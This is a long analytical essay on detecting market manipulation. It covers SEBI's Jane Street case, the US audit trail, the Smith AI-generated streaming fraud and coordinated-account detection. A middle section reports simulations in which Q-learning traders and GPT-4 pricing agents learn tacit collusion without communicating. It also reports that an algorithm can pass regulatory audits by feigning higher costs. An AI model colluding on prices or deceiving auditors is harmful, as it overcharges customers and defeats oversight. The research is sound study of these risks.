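Heavy trading near the close on an expiry day can be innocent. An arbitrageur who has bought shares and sold options against them needs to sell the shares in the final half hour so that the sale price matches the average that settles the options. Other hedgers face the same deadline.

Jane Street's trades look suspicious because it was selling when a hedger with its bearish options exposure would have bought. On 10 July 2024 it sold 28 billion rupees' worth of bank shares and futures in the last hour, accounting for more than 37% of the trading in each of 11 single-share futures. Over the same hour, its bearish exposure through options rose from 272 billion to 442 billion rupees.

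The price evidence favors Jane Street. SEBI describes a sharp fall in the index over the last 45 to 60 minutes, but its table shows Bank Nifty futures at 52,283 when Jane Street began selling them and 52,312 when it stopped. Eight of the 11 single-share futures also ended the selling period higher. These figures support what the firm's lawyer, Darius Khambata, told the appeal tribunal in October 2026, that the banks' shares rose when Jane Street sold (Deccan Chronicle, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*, 2026). The selling may still have kept prices from rising further, and an attempt to manipulate a price can fail, but SEBI has to show any price effect it claims.

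The trades of 15 May 2025 are more awkward for the firm because the exchange had warned it in February, on SEBI's instructions, to avoid large option exposures and this pattern of trading. That May afternoon, Jane Street bought 74 billion rupees' worth of futures on Nifty and its member companies, and by the close it had a bullish exposure of 383 billion rupees through options. It bought none of the shares themselves, which SEBI reads as an attempt to appear compliant. The warning bears on intent, since the firm could no longer say that nobody had objected, but it doesn't help to show that the trades moved the index.

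### What the firm may see

SEBI lifted the trading ban in July 2025, after Jane Street had deposited the money, according to NSE's notice to its members, *SEBI directions in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025). Deccan Chronicle reported that the firm had not resumed trading in India by October 2026.

Jane Street's appeal is before the Securities Appellate Tribunal, which hears challenges to SEBI's decisions. On 4 September 2026 the firm argued that surveillance reports by the exchange and SEBI's own review had found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan (2026), in *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*). SEBI's chronology lists a report the exchange delivered in November 2024 but doesn't give its conclusions. An early report that found no manipulation would carry weight if it covered shares, futures and options together, but a review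 of each market alone could easily have missed what SEBI alleges. The same exchange sent the February warning, which called the trading apparently "fraudulent and manipulative".

The October hearings were about access to records. Jane Street wants the order logs, with times, prices, quantities and the names of its counterparties, which SEBI blacked out. Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reports SEBI's reply that it has already handed over what it relied on, that the investigation is continuing, and that the names are irrelevant because it does not accuse the counterparties of collusion. On 7 October the tribunal asked SEBI to specify what it had shared beyond its legal duty, according to Business Standard's *SAT seeks details of documents Sebi shared with Jane Street beyond duty* (2026). The tribunal reserved its decision on 21 October, and no ruling appears to have followed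 by early December.

SEBI's argument about the names is sound on whether Jane Street pushed up prices, since a purchase moves the price by the same amount whoever sells. It is weaker on the claim that Jane Street lured small investors into bad trades. If most buyers of its calls were professional firms that watch the shares as closely as Jane Street does, few of them were misled. SEBI can reply that under Indian case law, proof of manipulation makes separate proof of inducement unnecessary.

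The algorithm used against the football club Skënderbeu was secret. Jane Street knows SEBI's method, and anyone can criticise its arithmetic, but the firm lacks the data to run it on the rest of the market. SEBI could meet most of this need by sharing the data with each name replaced by a code and a label such as "individual" or "trading firm".

In September 2026, SEBI acted against two related Indian entities, Prrsaar Sampada and Chaubara Eats, over similar allegations. SEBI alleges that they alternated futures trades to distort prices and trigger options orders from which they profited, according to The New Indian Express's *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026). The alleged scheme targeted smaller, less liquid stocks, where the same amount of money moves prices much further, so manipulation is more plausible there than in the shares of India's largest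 banks.

### The records such a case needs

SEBI could match one firm's trades in shares, futures and options to the second because a single exchange held the records for all three and each trader had a tax number on file. American regulators had nothing comparable on 6 May 2010, the day of the "flash crash", when the Dow Jones share index fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss within minutes. Trading was spread over many exchanges and private venues, whose records had different formats and no common customer number. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares and options, and the CFTC, which regulates futures, needed almost five months to publish a full account. They traced the crash to an automated order to sell 75,000 share-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion, in an already volatile market.

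The SEC responded in 2012 with a rule requiring the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, and firms began reporting to it in 2020. The trail records every order for a US-listed share or option from the time a broker receives it to the final trade, including any changes, cancellations and transfers between venues. Each step has a time stamp, and each customer has one identifier across all brokers, so an analyst can find a customer who bought bank shares through one broker while selling calls on them through another.

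The audit trail leaves out futures, though, because the CFTC regulates them. Futures made up more than half of Jane Street's purchases on the morning of 17 January 2024 and about 94% of its sales in the last hour on 10 July. If the same trades had taken place in the US, an analyst with only the audit trail would have seen the option positions but only a small part of the trades that allegedly moved the index. The audit trail would also miss the sale that set off the flash crash.

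The system has also had funding and privacy problems. The exchanges dismissed the first contractor in 2019 and gave the work to FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body. The original 2025 budget was nearly $250 million, several times what the SEC expected when it approved the plan in 2016. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the funding arrangement because the SEC had not justified letting the exchanges pass all their costs on to brokers.

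Investors sued in 2024, arguing that the government may not collect everyone's trades without suspicion of wrongdoing. In February 2025 the SEC dropped the requirement to report individuals' names, addresses and years of birth, and its new chairman, Paul Atkins, began a wider review later that year. At the start of 2026, the audit trail's funding and scope were both in dispute. Removing these personal details does little harm to surveillance, because a consistent code for each customer is enough to find a pattern, and regulators can ask the broker who the customer is once they have a reason.

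## Trading and pricing algorithms that collude without an agreement

Economists call it algorithmic collusion when AI trading or pricing programs learn to produce prices or profits above the competitive level, though nobody designed them to do so. Most of the evidence comes from simulations. A complete record of every customer's orders would help regulators trace one firm's scheme across several markets, but it would help much less if several firms' programs had each learned to compete less because it was more profitable.

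### Why traders gain by holding back

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market for an asset that expires at the end of each period, like an option on its last day. Two trading programs know exactly what the asset will be worth. Noise traders buy and sell at random, and a third group, here called price-only investors, buys when the price is below its usual level and sells when it is above. A market maker sets the price after seeing the combined orders of the programs and the noise traders, but not who sent them.

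Suppose the asset is worth one dollar more than usual and each share bought raises its price by one cent. A program that buys x shares then makes x × (1 − 0.01 × total shares bought) dollars.

| | Shares bought by each program | Rise in price | Profit of each program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 33.3 and 33.3 | 67 cents | $11.11 and $11.11 |
| Both act as a cartel | 25 and 25 | 50 cents | $12.50 and $12.50 |
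| One breaks ranks | 37.5 and 25 | 62.5 cents | $14.06 and $9.38 |

The cartel makes 12.5% more than the competitors and leaves the price further from the asset's true value. But either member can increase its own profit by buying more, so the cartel lasts only if something deters both members from doing so.

### How the programs learn

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and receives a numerical reward after each one. It gradually learns to favour the actions that have brought the highest rewards, without anyone telling it which are right.

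Dou and colleagues used a simple version called Q-learning, in which the program keeps a table of how much each trade size seems to be worth in each situation. The situation consists of the last period's price and value and the current value. After each trade, the program updates one entry:

new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit just made + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation).

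The programs trade at random at first and rely more and more on their tables. They cannot communicate and have no information about whom they are trading against. Dou and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times and ended each run only when no program had changed its strategy for a million periods.

### Punishment or a shared mistake

The programs ended up colluding in two different ways, depending on how much random trading there was.

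| | Little random trading | Heavy random trading |
|---|---|---|
| What holds the programs back | Fear of punishment, in effect | A shared learning bias |
| Response after one program breaks ranks | Both trade aggressively | None |
| Average profit per program | About 54 | About 54 |
| Average losses | Price-only investors 108 | Price-only investors 88, noise traders 20 |
| Effect of valuing future profits more | More collusion | Almost none |

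When random trading is light, each program can tell from the price whether the other traded heavily. Early on, aggressive trading looks most profitable because the other program is acting at random. Once both trade aggressively, profits fall, and through occasional experiments they learn that restraint earns more after a period in which the price moved only moderately. After a large price move, aggressive trading still looks most profitable. The prospect of that aggressive trading, and the lower profits it brings, discourages each program from trading heavily in the first place.

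Dou and colleagues tested this by adding an unexpected random order. An order equal to 0.25% of a program's usual trade caused no reaction. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all set off similarly aggressive trading in the next period, which soon faded. When the researchers removed the last price from the programs' memory, the collusion disappeared.

With heavy random trading, the price reveals little about what the other program did, so punishment cannot sustain collusion. A learning bias produces it instead. Suppose a large trade is worth 10 on average and a small one 9. If bad luck lowers a program's estimate for the large trade to 8, it switches to the small one and seldom finds out that it was wrong. If good luck raises the estimate to 12, the program keeps making large trades until the estimate falls back to 10. Only underestimates last, and they mostly affect large trades, whose results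 depend more on luck. Both programs therefore become too cautious, and each profits from the other's caution. The same thing happened at every level of random trading when there were few price-only investors, because prices then carried too little information for punishment to work.

On a scale from 0 (competition) to 1 (a perfect cartel), the programs averaged about 0.75 when random trading was light, and their profits were about 10% above the competitive level. In the one-dollar example, the price would rise by about 58 cents instead of the 67 cents expected under competition. In both kinds of market, more collusion meant less accurate prices and lower liquidity. Adding traders, up to nine, generally weakened the collusion.

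It is uncertain whether real trading programs would learn to collude. The simulations needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one period a second during US stock-market hours, even 20 million would take more than three years. Trading firms train programs in simulated markets, which is much faster, but the programs in this study learned against the same rivals they later traded with, whereas a bank's program would face rivals it had not trained against.

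### Language models that set prices

Language models need no such training. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues found in *Ex Machina* that language models also behaved systematically differently from Q-learning programs when deciding whether to withdraw money from a mutual fund.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes an experiment in which two copies of GPT-4 set prices for similar products over 300 rounds. Each product cost $1 to make. Each copy saw both firms' prices for the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself, but it could not send messages. The competitive price was $1.47, and a single owner of both firms would have charged $1.92.

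The researchers told the model to maximise long-run profit and tested two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. In the first, they added that it should not "take actions which undermine profitability". In the second, they added that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Prices ended above the competitive level with both versions. They averaged $1.69 with the second and were substantially higher with the first, which brought profits close to monopoly levels.

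Fish and colleagues found that notes about avoiding a price war lead a model to raise its prices. When they restarted runs from an earlier point and replaced the model's notes with such a sentence, its next price rose by about four cents. But only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the models' plans mentioned a price war, so an investigator who searched the logs for the phrase would have found little.

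Actual retaliation was weak. With the first set of instructions, a model typically responded to a 10-cent cut by its rival with a cut of about one cent in the next round and about two cents in the long run. At the monopoly price, each firm earns about 34 a round. A firm that cut its price to $1.66 would earn about 41, and still about 39 after its rival's long-run response. Large cuts might have provoked more retaliation, but on these figures the models' tendency not to cut prices did more to keep prices high than retaliation did. When Fish and colleagues paired the two sets of instructions, the model whose instructions mentioned undercutting earned more.

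Later experiments show that the result depends on the model and on how a firm uses it:

- In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2, using the first set of instructions. Prices averaged $1.79.
- Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, used DeepSeek-V3.1 in the same market. With the first set of instructions, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price but only about 5% above the monopoly price. With the second, the average was below the competitive price.
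- Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied identical products, where all customers buy from the cheapest seller. Models that set a price every round from the full price history kept prices high. Models that updated their pricing only every 25 rounds, from a summary of their own results, moved towards the competitive price.

*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) tested LLMs in markets with several products, and the models divided the products between them. An outsider could easily mistake that for ordinary specialisation.

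### Petrol stations in Germany

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which must report every price change to a public database. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu published a study of its effects in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2024, after a working paper in 2020.

Nobody had a list of the stations that used the software, so the economists inferred which ones had adopted it from sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how fast it responded to rivals. According to the working paper, stations with local competitors raised their margins by about 9% on average after adopting the software, while stations without local competitors did not. Where two stations competed, margins stayed the same if only one adopted and rose by 28% if both did. The increase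 began about a year after both had adopted, which would fit programs that needed time to learn.

Better demand forecasts are an unlikely explanation for the higher margins, because they should have helped stations without competitors too. The evidence is weaker on adoption dates, which are inferred. Stations that choose software may also differ from those that don't, so the economists used decisions by the brands' headquarters to predict which stations would adopt it. Their data cover margins but not how the software set prices, so they cannot tell whether it punished rivals' price cuts or was slow to cut prices itself.

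### What a supervisor could see

Prices above the competitive level are the most direct sign of collusion, but a supervisor has to know that level to spot them. Fish and colleagues could calculate it because they had invented the market. For petrol, a supervisor can estimate it from wholesale prices, which give a good idea of costs. For most products, only the seller knows its costs.

Unusually stable prices are a traditional sign of a human cartel. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes how electricity regulators routinely look for compressed prices and for producers who withhold supply together. But AI sellers can keep prices high without keeping them steady. In some of Bichler and colleagues' mixed markets, one model set a high price, the other stayed just below it, and the first occasionally cut its price to win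 customers before raising it again.

Many cartels hold together by punishing price cuts, but competitors also respond when a rival cuts its price. A response therefore suggests collusion only if the seller cuts its price further than its short-run interest requires, which again depends on its costs and customers. In Fish and colleagues' market, a seller that always chose the most profitable price for the current round would match about 42% of a small cut near the competitive price. The supposedly collusive models matched about 10%.

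### Auditing one firm's prices

A regulator could instead check whether a single seller kept passing up profitable price cuts. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Jason Hartline and colleagues, 2024) proposes such an audit, based on "calibrated regret". For each price the seller used, the auditor takes all the rounds at that price and calculates how much more the seller would have made by charging a different price, with rivals' prices unchanged. A seller that competes well should have little regret in the long run.

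In Fish and colleagues' market, a firm at the monopoly price could have earned about 41 a round instead of 34 by changing its price, a regret of about 7. At the competitive price, its regret would be zero. A regret audit needs neither messages nor proof of intent, and it would also apply to collusion through a learning bias, where there is no punishment to find.

However, the regret can be small. In Dou and colleagues' market with little random trading, one program could have raised its profit by only about 3% by deviating from the collusion for one period, so an auditor would need a lot of data to detect the regret.

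The audit also relies on several assumptions:

- The auditor can estimate what the seller would have sold at other prices. The seller therefore has to try different prices now and then, and the 2024 proposal asks that any good algorithm can be adapted to do this at little cost.
- Short-run profit is a fair standard. A shop that avoids price cuts because it dislikes annoying recent customers would have regret without colluding.
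- The seller's apparent costs are real.

The last assumption is the easiest to exploit. A firm with costs of $1 that charges the monopoly price of $1.92 behaves exactly like an honest firm with costs of about $1.53. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows that an algorithm can pass even the paper's improved audit by pretending to have higher costs. Invoices and accounts would expose the false costs.

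Hartline and colleagues also explain why the auditor should check each price separately. A looser test compares the seller's results with those of one fixed price used throughout, but a rival can manoeuvre an algorithm that passes only this test into charging too much.

### Innocent likeness and quiet collusion

Two shops that give the same model the same cost data may well get the same price without colluding, much as the three stock-picking models agreed without any contact. Garra's sellers usually charged similar prices, even in the many runs that ended close to the competitive level. A supervisor who treated similar prices as evidence of overcharging would have wrongly accused the sellers in those runs.

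Sellers that use the same pricing algorithm can harm customers without agreeing to collude. Bichler and colleagues tested seven standard learning algorithms, including one called UCB, against each other and themselves. Of the 21 pairings without UCB, 20 ended near the competitive price. Two copies of UCB kept prices at 93% of the way from cost to the highest price allowed. UCB chooses prices by a fixed formula, so prices probably stayed high because the two copies tried the same prices at the same time and seldom learned what undercutting would earn.

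Trading records alone cannot show whether programs are keeping prices high by responding to each other. A regulator with copies of the programs could test this by hiding the rival's prices from one of them and running the market again. If prices fell, the programs had been responding to each other. If prices stayed high, the cause would be something else, such as a shared bias or high costs.

Anomaly detection can also miss collusion that was there from the start. The signals that expose a fixed match or an insider (an odd price, odd timing, accounts that act alike) depend on a contrast with normal behaviour. In Germany, economists had years of prices from before the software arrived. If programs have set prices since a market opened, there is no earlier period to compare. Prices from another venue can't serve as a reference if the same programs trade there. Comparing places that have one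 adopter with places that have two could still work, if both kinds exist.

More capable programs might be easier to catch, because the bubbles and crashes they can cause are visible in prices. In a follow-up paper, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, trading programs that plan ahead learned to buy together, inflate a bubble and then sell together. Field data on such behavior are scarce, as Goldstein (2026) noted in a presentation to the European Central Bank's forum, so the researchers rely on simulations.

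### Where the law requires an agreement

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. In 2007 the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* that a lawsuit cannot proceed on parallel conduct without facts that suggest an agreement. European law also covers looser "concerted practices", but the Court of Justice ruled in the *Wood Pulp* case in 1993 that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation.

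A regulator could therefore prove that two programs kept prices too high and still have no legal case. The betting patterns in the Skënderbeu appeals were evidence of conduct that the rules prohibited, whereas the programs' conduct may be lawful. Aaron Brown makes a version of this point against Dou and colleagues in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), asking how there can be secret agreements without agreements. Dou and colleagues define collusion by its effects and acknowledge that the law does not. Brown's objection to the word "collusion" is sound, but it doesn't reduce other investors' losses.

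A statistical finding still gives investigators a reason to look for an agreement. They can ask whether competitors chose the same software on the understanding that others would, or shared private data through it. The Justice Department's 2024 lawsuit against RealPage, whose software recommends rents, relied on landlords' alleged agreements to share such data. Companies are also less able to plead ignorance than they may think. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

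Where there is no agreement to find, regulators would need rules about outcomes, such as a compulsory audit, and somebody to hold responsible. Idowu and colleagues point out that coordination is hard to attribute to a particular program, and that a firm can replace a penalised program with a slightly altered copy. Restricting the programs' memory could backfire. Dou and colleagues warn that it may strengthen the learning bias while weakening punishment among them.

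Garra tried three remedies on the DeepSeek sellers. A warning in the instructions lowered prices but left some above the competitive level. Deducting the expected damages for overcharging brought prices close to that level. Adding an active third seller worked best, pushing prices below the competitive level for the enlarged market. Deducting damages requires a regulator that can measure the overcharge, whereas a new competitor lowers prices without anyone detecting the collusion.

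## AI-generated songs and automated streams

Michael Smith, a musician from Cornelius, North Carolina, put hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs on music streaming services and had automated accounts play them billions of times. He planned the fraud in emails that prosecutors later quoted, whereas the pricing programs in the previous section kept prices high without anyone planning it.

A federal grand jury in Manhattan charged Michael Smith with wire fraud, conspiracy and money laundering (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States of America v. Michael Smith*, 2024). He pleaded guilty in March 2026 to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud. Judge John Koeltl sentenced him on 6 October 2026 to 18 months in prison (U.S. Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). Complex had reported an expected sentence of 46 to 57 months. Smith must also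 forfeit $8,091,843.64, according to Stereogum, and faces two years of supervision after his release (Cowen, *Music Streaming Fraudster Gets 18 Months in Prison*, 2026).

### Why false streams cost other musicians money

Streaming services generally don't pay a fixed price per play. They put a share of their revenue into royalty pools, some for songwriters and some for performers and record companies, and each pool is shared out in proportion to plays. In the United States, a nonprofit called the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC) collects the songwriters' royalties for reproducing songs and pays them out. A musician therefore receives

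pool × musician's plays / (genuine plays + false plays).

Suppose a pool holds $1,000 and listeners play 200,000 songs, so each play earns half a cent. A band with 20,000 plays gets $100. If bots add 50,000 false plays, each play earns only 0.4 cents. The fraudster collects $200 and the band gets $80, although it has as many listeners as before.

Subscription fees for bot accounts cover only a small part of the royalties the accounts generate. In 2017 Smith estimated that each account could play 636 songs a day at half a cent each, earning about $95 a month, when an ordinary subscription cost about $10. Other subscribers' money made up nearly all of the difference.

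Smith's lawyers argued that the scheme had hardly affected any artist (Cooke, 2026, *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*). That is plausible for each individual musician. Eight million dollars over seven years is less than $1.2 million a year, so if the pools paid out ten billion dollars a year, an honest musician would lose about 12 cents of every $1,000. But these losses add up to eight million dollars, and their small size helps explain why victims didn't raise the alarm.

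### What AI contributed

The scheme began without AI. Smith first streamed his own music and a publicist's catalogue, then tried to sell false plays to other musicians, but he never had enough songs. "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down," he wrote in May 2019.

From October 2018, Smith streamed AI-generated songs, and the head of an AI music company was soon sending him thousands of them a week. Under their contract, Smith paid the company $2,000 a month for 1,000 to 10,000 songs (20 cents to $2 each), or 15% of the revenue if that was more. He gave the files random titles such as "Zygotic Washstands" and credited them to invented artists such as "Calm Knuckles".

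A Danish case shows how much the number of songs matters. An appeal court there raised a man's prison sentence to 24 months for using bots to inflate the plays of 689 tracks, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*. Smith claimed more than four billion plays. Spread over 689 songs, they would have averaged 5.8 million each, enough to make every song a hit.

Smith played AI-generated songs with simple scripts. The UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO, reports that fraudsters now also use AI to create and manage bots. Some of its evidence comes from advertisements by companies that sell false streams, and these companies have a reason to exaggerate.

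### Plays per song, per account and per payee

Smith wrote in February 2024 that his music had generated over four billion streams since 2019. Prosecutors put the number of AI songs at "hundreds of thousands". If that means between 200,000 and 900,000, each song averaged between about 4,400 and 20,000 plays over five years, across several services.

| Plays counted by | Number | Average plays a day for each |
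|---|---|---|
| Song | 200,000 to 900,000 | 2 to 11 |
| Account | Up to 10,000 | 215 or more |
| Payee | 1 | 2.2 million |

In the indictment's looser version of this arithmetic, a billion streams spread over tens of thousands of songs would give each song only "a couple of" plays. The correct figure is at least 11,000 plays per song. A couple of plays a day on each service would be closer.

Suppose a service investigates every song with more than T plays a month. A fraudster who wants S plays a month can stay below the threshold by spreading them evenly over more than S / T songs. In April 2023 Smith's songs had 80.9 million plays on YouTube Music, according to Tom's Hardware's *American jailed for commanding 10,000 bots to stream his own AI-generated songs*. With a threshold of 10,000 plays, he would have needed about 8,100 songs to avoid investigation, and he had at least 25 times as many.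 A threshold of 100 might have caught him, but it would also have flagged many unknown bands with a few loyal fans.

Totals per account give a better signal. At Smith's 2017 rate, each account played music around the clock, which no person does. His later plays, spread over 10,000 accounts, come to about eight hours a day per account, which a café or someone who leaves music on might match. A fraudster can weaken this signal too by adding accounts, much as a bettor can split a stake among several, but each new account needs another subscription, while a new song may cost 20 cents.

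Payees are the hardest part of the scheme for a fraudster to multiply because the money has to reach somebody. Tom's Hardware reports that Smith's 80.9 million plays were nearly nine times Taylor Swift's in the same month. That would give Swift only about nine million, which seems low for a worldwide service, so the comparison may cover only one type of subscription. Even a fraction of Smith's total would be extraordinary for an unknown songwriter.

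A large total still doesn't prove fraud, since an honest company may own a huge catalogue of background music. The service can also check how many people are listening. If 10,000 accounts had produced all 80.9 million plays, each would have played Smith's songs about 270 times a day. It would have taken about 135,000 honest listeners, each playing 20 of his songs a day, to reach the same total. Only the service has the records to run this check, which resembles the Polymarket test of whether accounts traded mostly with each other.

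Since 2024, Spotify has paid recording royalties only on songs with at least 1,000 plays in the past year. If Smith's plays had been spread evenly over four services, each song would have had about 220 to 980 plays a year on each service, so none would have qualified. A fraudster can concentrate plays on fewer songs to reach the threshold, but that makes each song easier to spot. Honest musicians with small audiences also lose royalties under the rule.

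### Warnings from 2018, payments until 2023

Smith and a collaborator, Jonathan Hay, released a jazz album in 2017 that did well until it was flagged for fraud, according to Longreads' *A Billion Streams and No Fans* (2025). In March 2018 a distributor, a company that delivers music to streaming services, warned Smith that one of his songs showed signs of streaming abuse. That October the distributor said it had "multiple reports of streaming abuse from different stores" and planned to remove his releases. In March 2019 a streaming service told another distributor that it believed he had committed fraud.

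The MLC stopped paying Smith in March or April 2023, about six years after the scheme began. Prosecutors charged him in September 2024.

At least one platform flagged Smith, in a dispute over what he called "my two albums". Wieduwilt (2026) is therefore only partly right in *Musician pleads guilty to $8M AI streaming fraud* that the MLC flagged the fraud and the platforms did not. The indictment describes no warning about the AI catalogue until the MLC acted, more than four years after the AI songs began streaming. This suggests that the services' checks worked much better on a few heavily played songs than on the AI catalogue, though prosecutors gave examples and may have left out other warnings.

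Unlike any single service, the MLC could see that one man was behind thousands of invented artists, because it received data from all the services and paid the songwriter. According to Music Business Worldwide, the MLC questioned how he could produce so much music so quickly. If he had written even 200,000 songs between October 2018 and March 2023, he would have averaged more than 120 a day. His representatives insisted that he was the "human" author.

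After the guilty plea, the MLC said it had "identified the fraud early". That is fair, since the MLC began collecting royalties only in 2021, but the scheme was already about four years old by then.

Smith responded to the warnings by demanding proof and saying that he had used promotion companies that claimed to be legitimate. An innocent musician might say the same, because a promoter can buy false plays without telling the client. Play counts may show that accounts are automated, but not who runs them. In this case, Smith's emails showed that he ran them. In October 2017 he had sent himself a breakdown of 1,040 bot accounts making 661,440 plays a day, worth about $1.2 million a year.

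The distributors' warnings did Smith little lasting harm because he could take his music elsewhere. The Music Fights Fraud Alliance, formed in 2023, now lets distributors and services share information about suspected fraud, as bookmakers do about suspicious bets. The alliance told the court that a "perceived lack of a legal risk" encourages people to manipulate streams. As of March 2026, the authorities had not disclosed the legal status of the AI company's chief executive or of the music promoter who worked with Smith.

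### What the services publish

Deezer, a French streaming service, publishes the most detailed figures on AI music. They cover tracks that are entirely AI-generated.

| | November 2025 | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tracks uploaded a day | 50,000 | 60,000 | 75,000 |
| Share of all uploads | 34% | 39% | 44% |
| Share of all plays | About 0.5% | 1–3% | 1–3% |
| Share of those plays judged fraudulent | Up to 70% | Up to 85% | About 85% |

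The three sets of figures come from Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*, *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* and *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply*. The 85% in the April column refers to 2025, according to SoundGuys' *Nearly half of all new music uploaded to Deezer is AI-generated* (2026), so it is not a new measurement. The law firm Venable (2026) still cited the April figures in September.

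Deezer also said that 8% of all plays in 2025 were fraudulent. If AI tracks had 1–3% of plays and 85% of those were fraudulent, they accounted for 0.85 to 2.55 of those eight percentage points. At least two thirds of the fraudulent plays that Deezer detects therefore go to music it doesn't classify as fully AI-generated. An AI label is a strong reason to check a track's plays, but a service that checked only AI tracks would miss most of the fraud.

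Deezer has used a tool to detect AI music since early 2025. Its researchers have shown that the software used to turn a model's output into sound can leave regular peaks in the recording's frequencies, which a program can learn to recognise. The tool may miss songs from a new generator that leaves different traces, so the 44% could be too low. Detecting false plays is a separate task that relies on account behaviour. Deezer excludes plays it judges fraudulent from the royalty calculation.

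The published figures don't include an error rate for either kind of detection, or the criteria for calling a play fraudulent. Keeping the criteria secret is understandable, as it was for Sportradar's algorithm, but it leaves unclear whether Deezer treats an AI label as evidence of fraud. If it does, the 85% figure is partly circular, like the high win rate of Polymarket accounts chosen partly for their profits.

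Other services publish less than Deezer. Apple Music has flagged two billion fraudulent streams and doubled its penalties, according to Hypebot's *Apple Music has flagged 2B fraudulent streams*, but the fraud rate can't be calculated without the total number of plays. Spotify said in September 2025 that it had removed more than 75 million spam tracks in a year, but didn't say how many were AI-generated. In April 2026, SoundGuys described Deezer as the only service that labels AI music and publishes the numbers.

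### Is there a reference price for a song?

For music, the nearest equivalent to other bookmakers' odds is a song's popularity elsewhere, measured by plays on rival services, web searches, radio play or ticket sales. Data companies such as Chartmetric already combine many of these measures for record labels looking for new talent. There is little public evidence that streaming services use these measures to decide who gets paid.

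Comparing plays across streaming services would not have exposed Smith, because his bots ran on Amazon Music, Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube Music, so his songs would have looked consistently, if modestly, popular. Search data is more independent, though bots can fake searches too. Ticket sales are harder to fake because a fraudster has to buy a seat for each fake fan, and ticket revenue, unlike streaming royalties, doesn't come from a shared pool.

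These comparisons are also much looser than those between bookmakers' odds, because no arbitrageur profits from making a song equally popular on Spotify and Deezer. Legitimate differences can last for years. A playlist can make a song popular on only one service, and people who play rain recordings to fall asleep rarely look up the artist or buy concert tickets. A service that withheld royalties from every artist without such signs of a fan base would penalize many honest musicians.

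The comparison would work better on a payee's whole catalogue than on single songs. "Calm Knuckles" could plausibly have had a handful of plays a day and no concerts. It would have been much harder to explain how a songwriter got 80.9 million plays in a month on one service under thousands of artist names that hardly anyone had searched for. The services would need to share payees' identities to add up these totals. The MLC can already do so for songwriters in the United States.

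## Networks of linked accounts on social media and AI services

Investigators could follow Michael Smith's royalties to a payee. Accounts that push a political message on social media usually earn no money, so researchers compare them with each other, much as Sirolly and colleagues compared Polymarket wallets by who traded with whom. Companies that sell access to AI models compare their customers' accounts in a similar way, because some people open thousands of accounts to copy a model's capabilities.

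### Joining accounts by what they share

Social media companies ban accounts that work together while misleading people about who runs them. Working together is lawful on its own, and campaign offices, charities and fan clubs all do it. Outside researchers can usually measure only the coordination and have to infer the deception.

To find linked accounts, researchers first record something each account did, such as the links it posted, the words it used or when it posted. A program then scores how similar each pair of accounts is and connects the pairs with high scores. The connected accounts form clusters, and a person reads their profiles and posts.

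Very popular links are nearly useless for this, because thousands of strangers share the same big news story. A common remedy gives each link a weight of

ln(number of accounts / number of accounts that shared the link).

Among 1,000 accounts, a link shared by 500 has a weight of 0.69, and one shared by only five has a weight of 5.30. To compare two accounts, the program adds up the squared weights of the links they have in common. If the squared weights of all an account's links add up to the same total for both accounts, the program divides by that total to get a score from 0 (no links in common) to 1 (identical links).

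Suppose accounts P, Q and R each posted the big news story and three of the rare links. P and Q have two rare links in common, while P and R have none.

| Pair | Similarity if all links count equally | Similarity with weights |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| P and R | 0.25 | 0.006 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the program joins P and Q and leaves R alone.

Some pairs of accounts will still look alike by chance. If 1,000 accounts each posted ten links chosen at random from a pool of 1,000, any given pair would have about a 1 in 12,000 chance of sharing at least three links. With 499,500 pairs, about 40 would do so by chance. Requiring four shared links would cut the expected number to about 0.5.

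Real people don't choose links at random, so two readers of the same small website will post far more of the same links than chance predicts. A test against chance can rule out luck, but shared tastes could still explain the overlap.

Timing alone cannot distinguish manipulation from legitimate automation. Two people who each post 20 times a day at random moments in the same 16 hours will post within a minute of each other nearly once a day, but within a second of each other only about once in ten weeks. Repeated posts in the same second therefore suggest that the accounts use software, but they could belong to a bot network or to two honest newsrooms that schedule their posts for nine o'clock.

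### Three platforms before an election

Cinus, Minici and Luceri (2024), in *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity*, applied this approach to public posts from May and June 2024 about the US presidential election. They collected the posts from X, Telegram and Facebook. The accounts in their data include Telegram channels and Facebook pages and groups.

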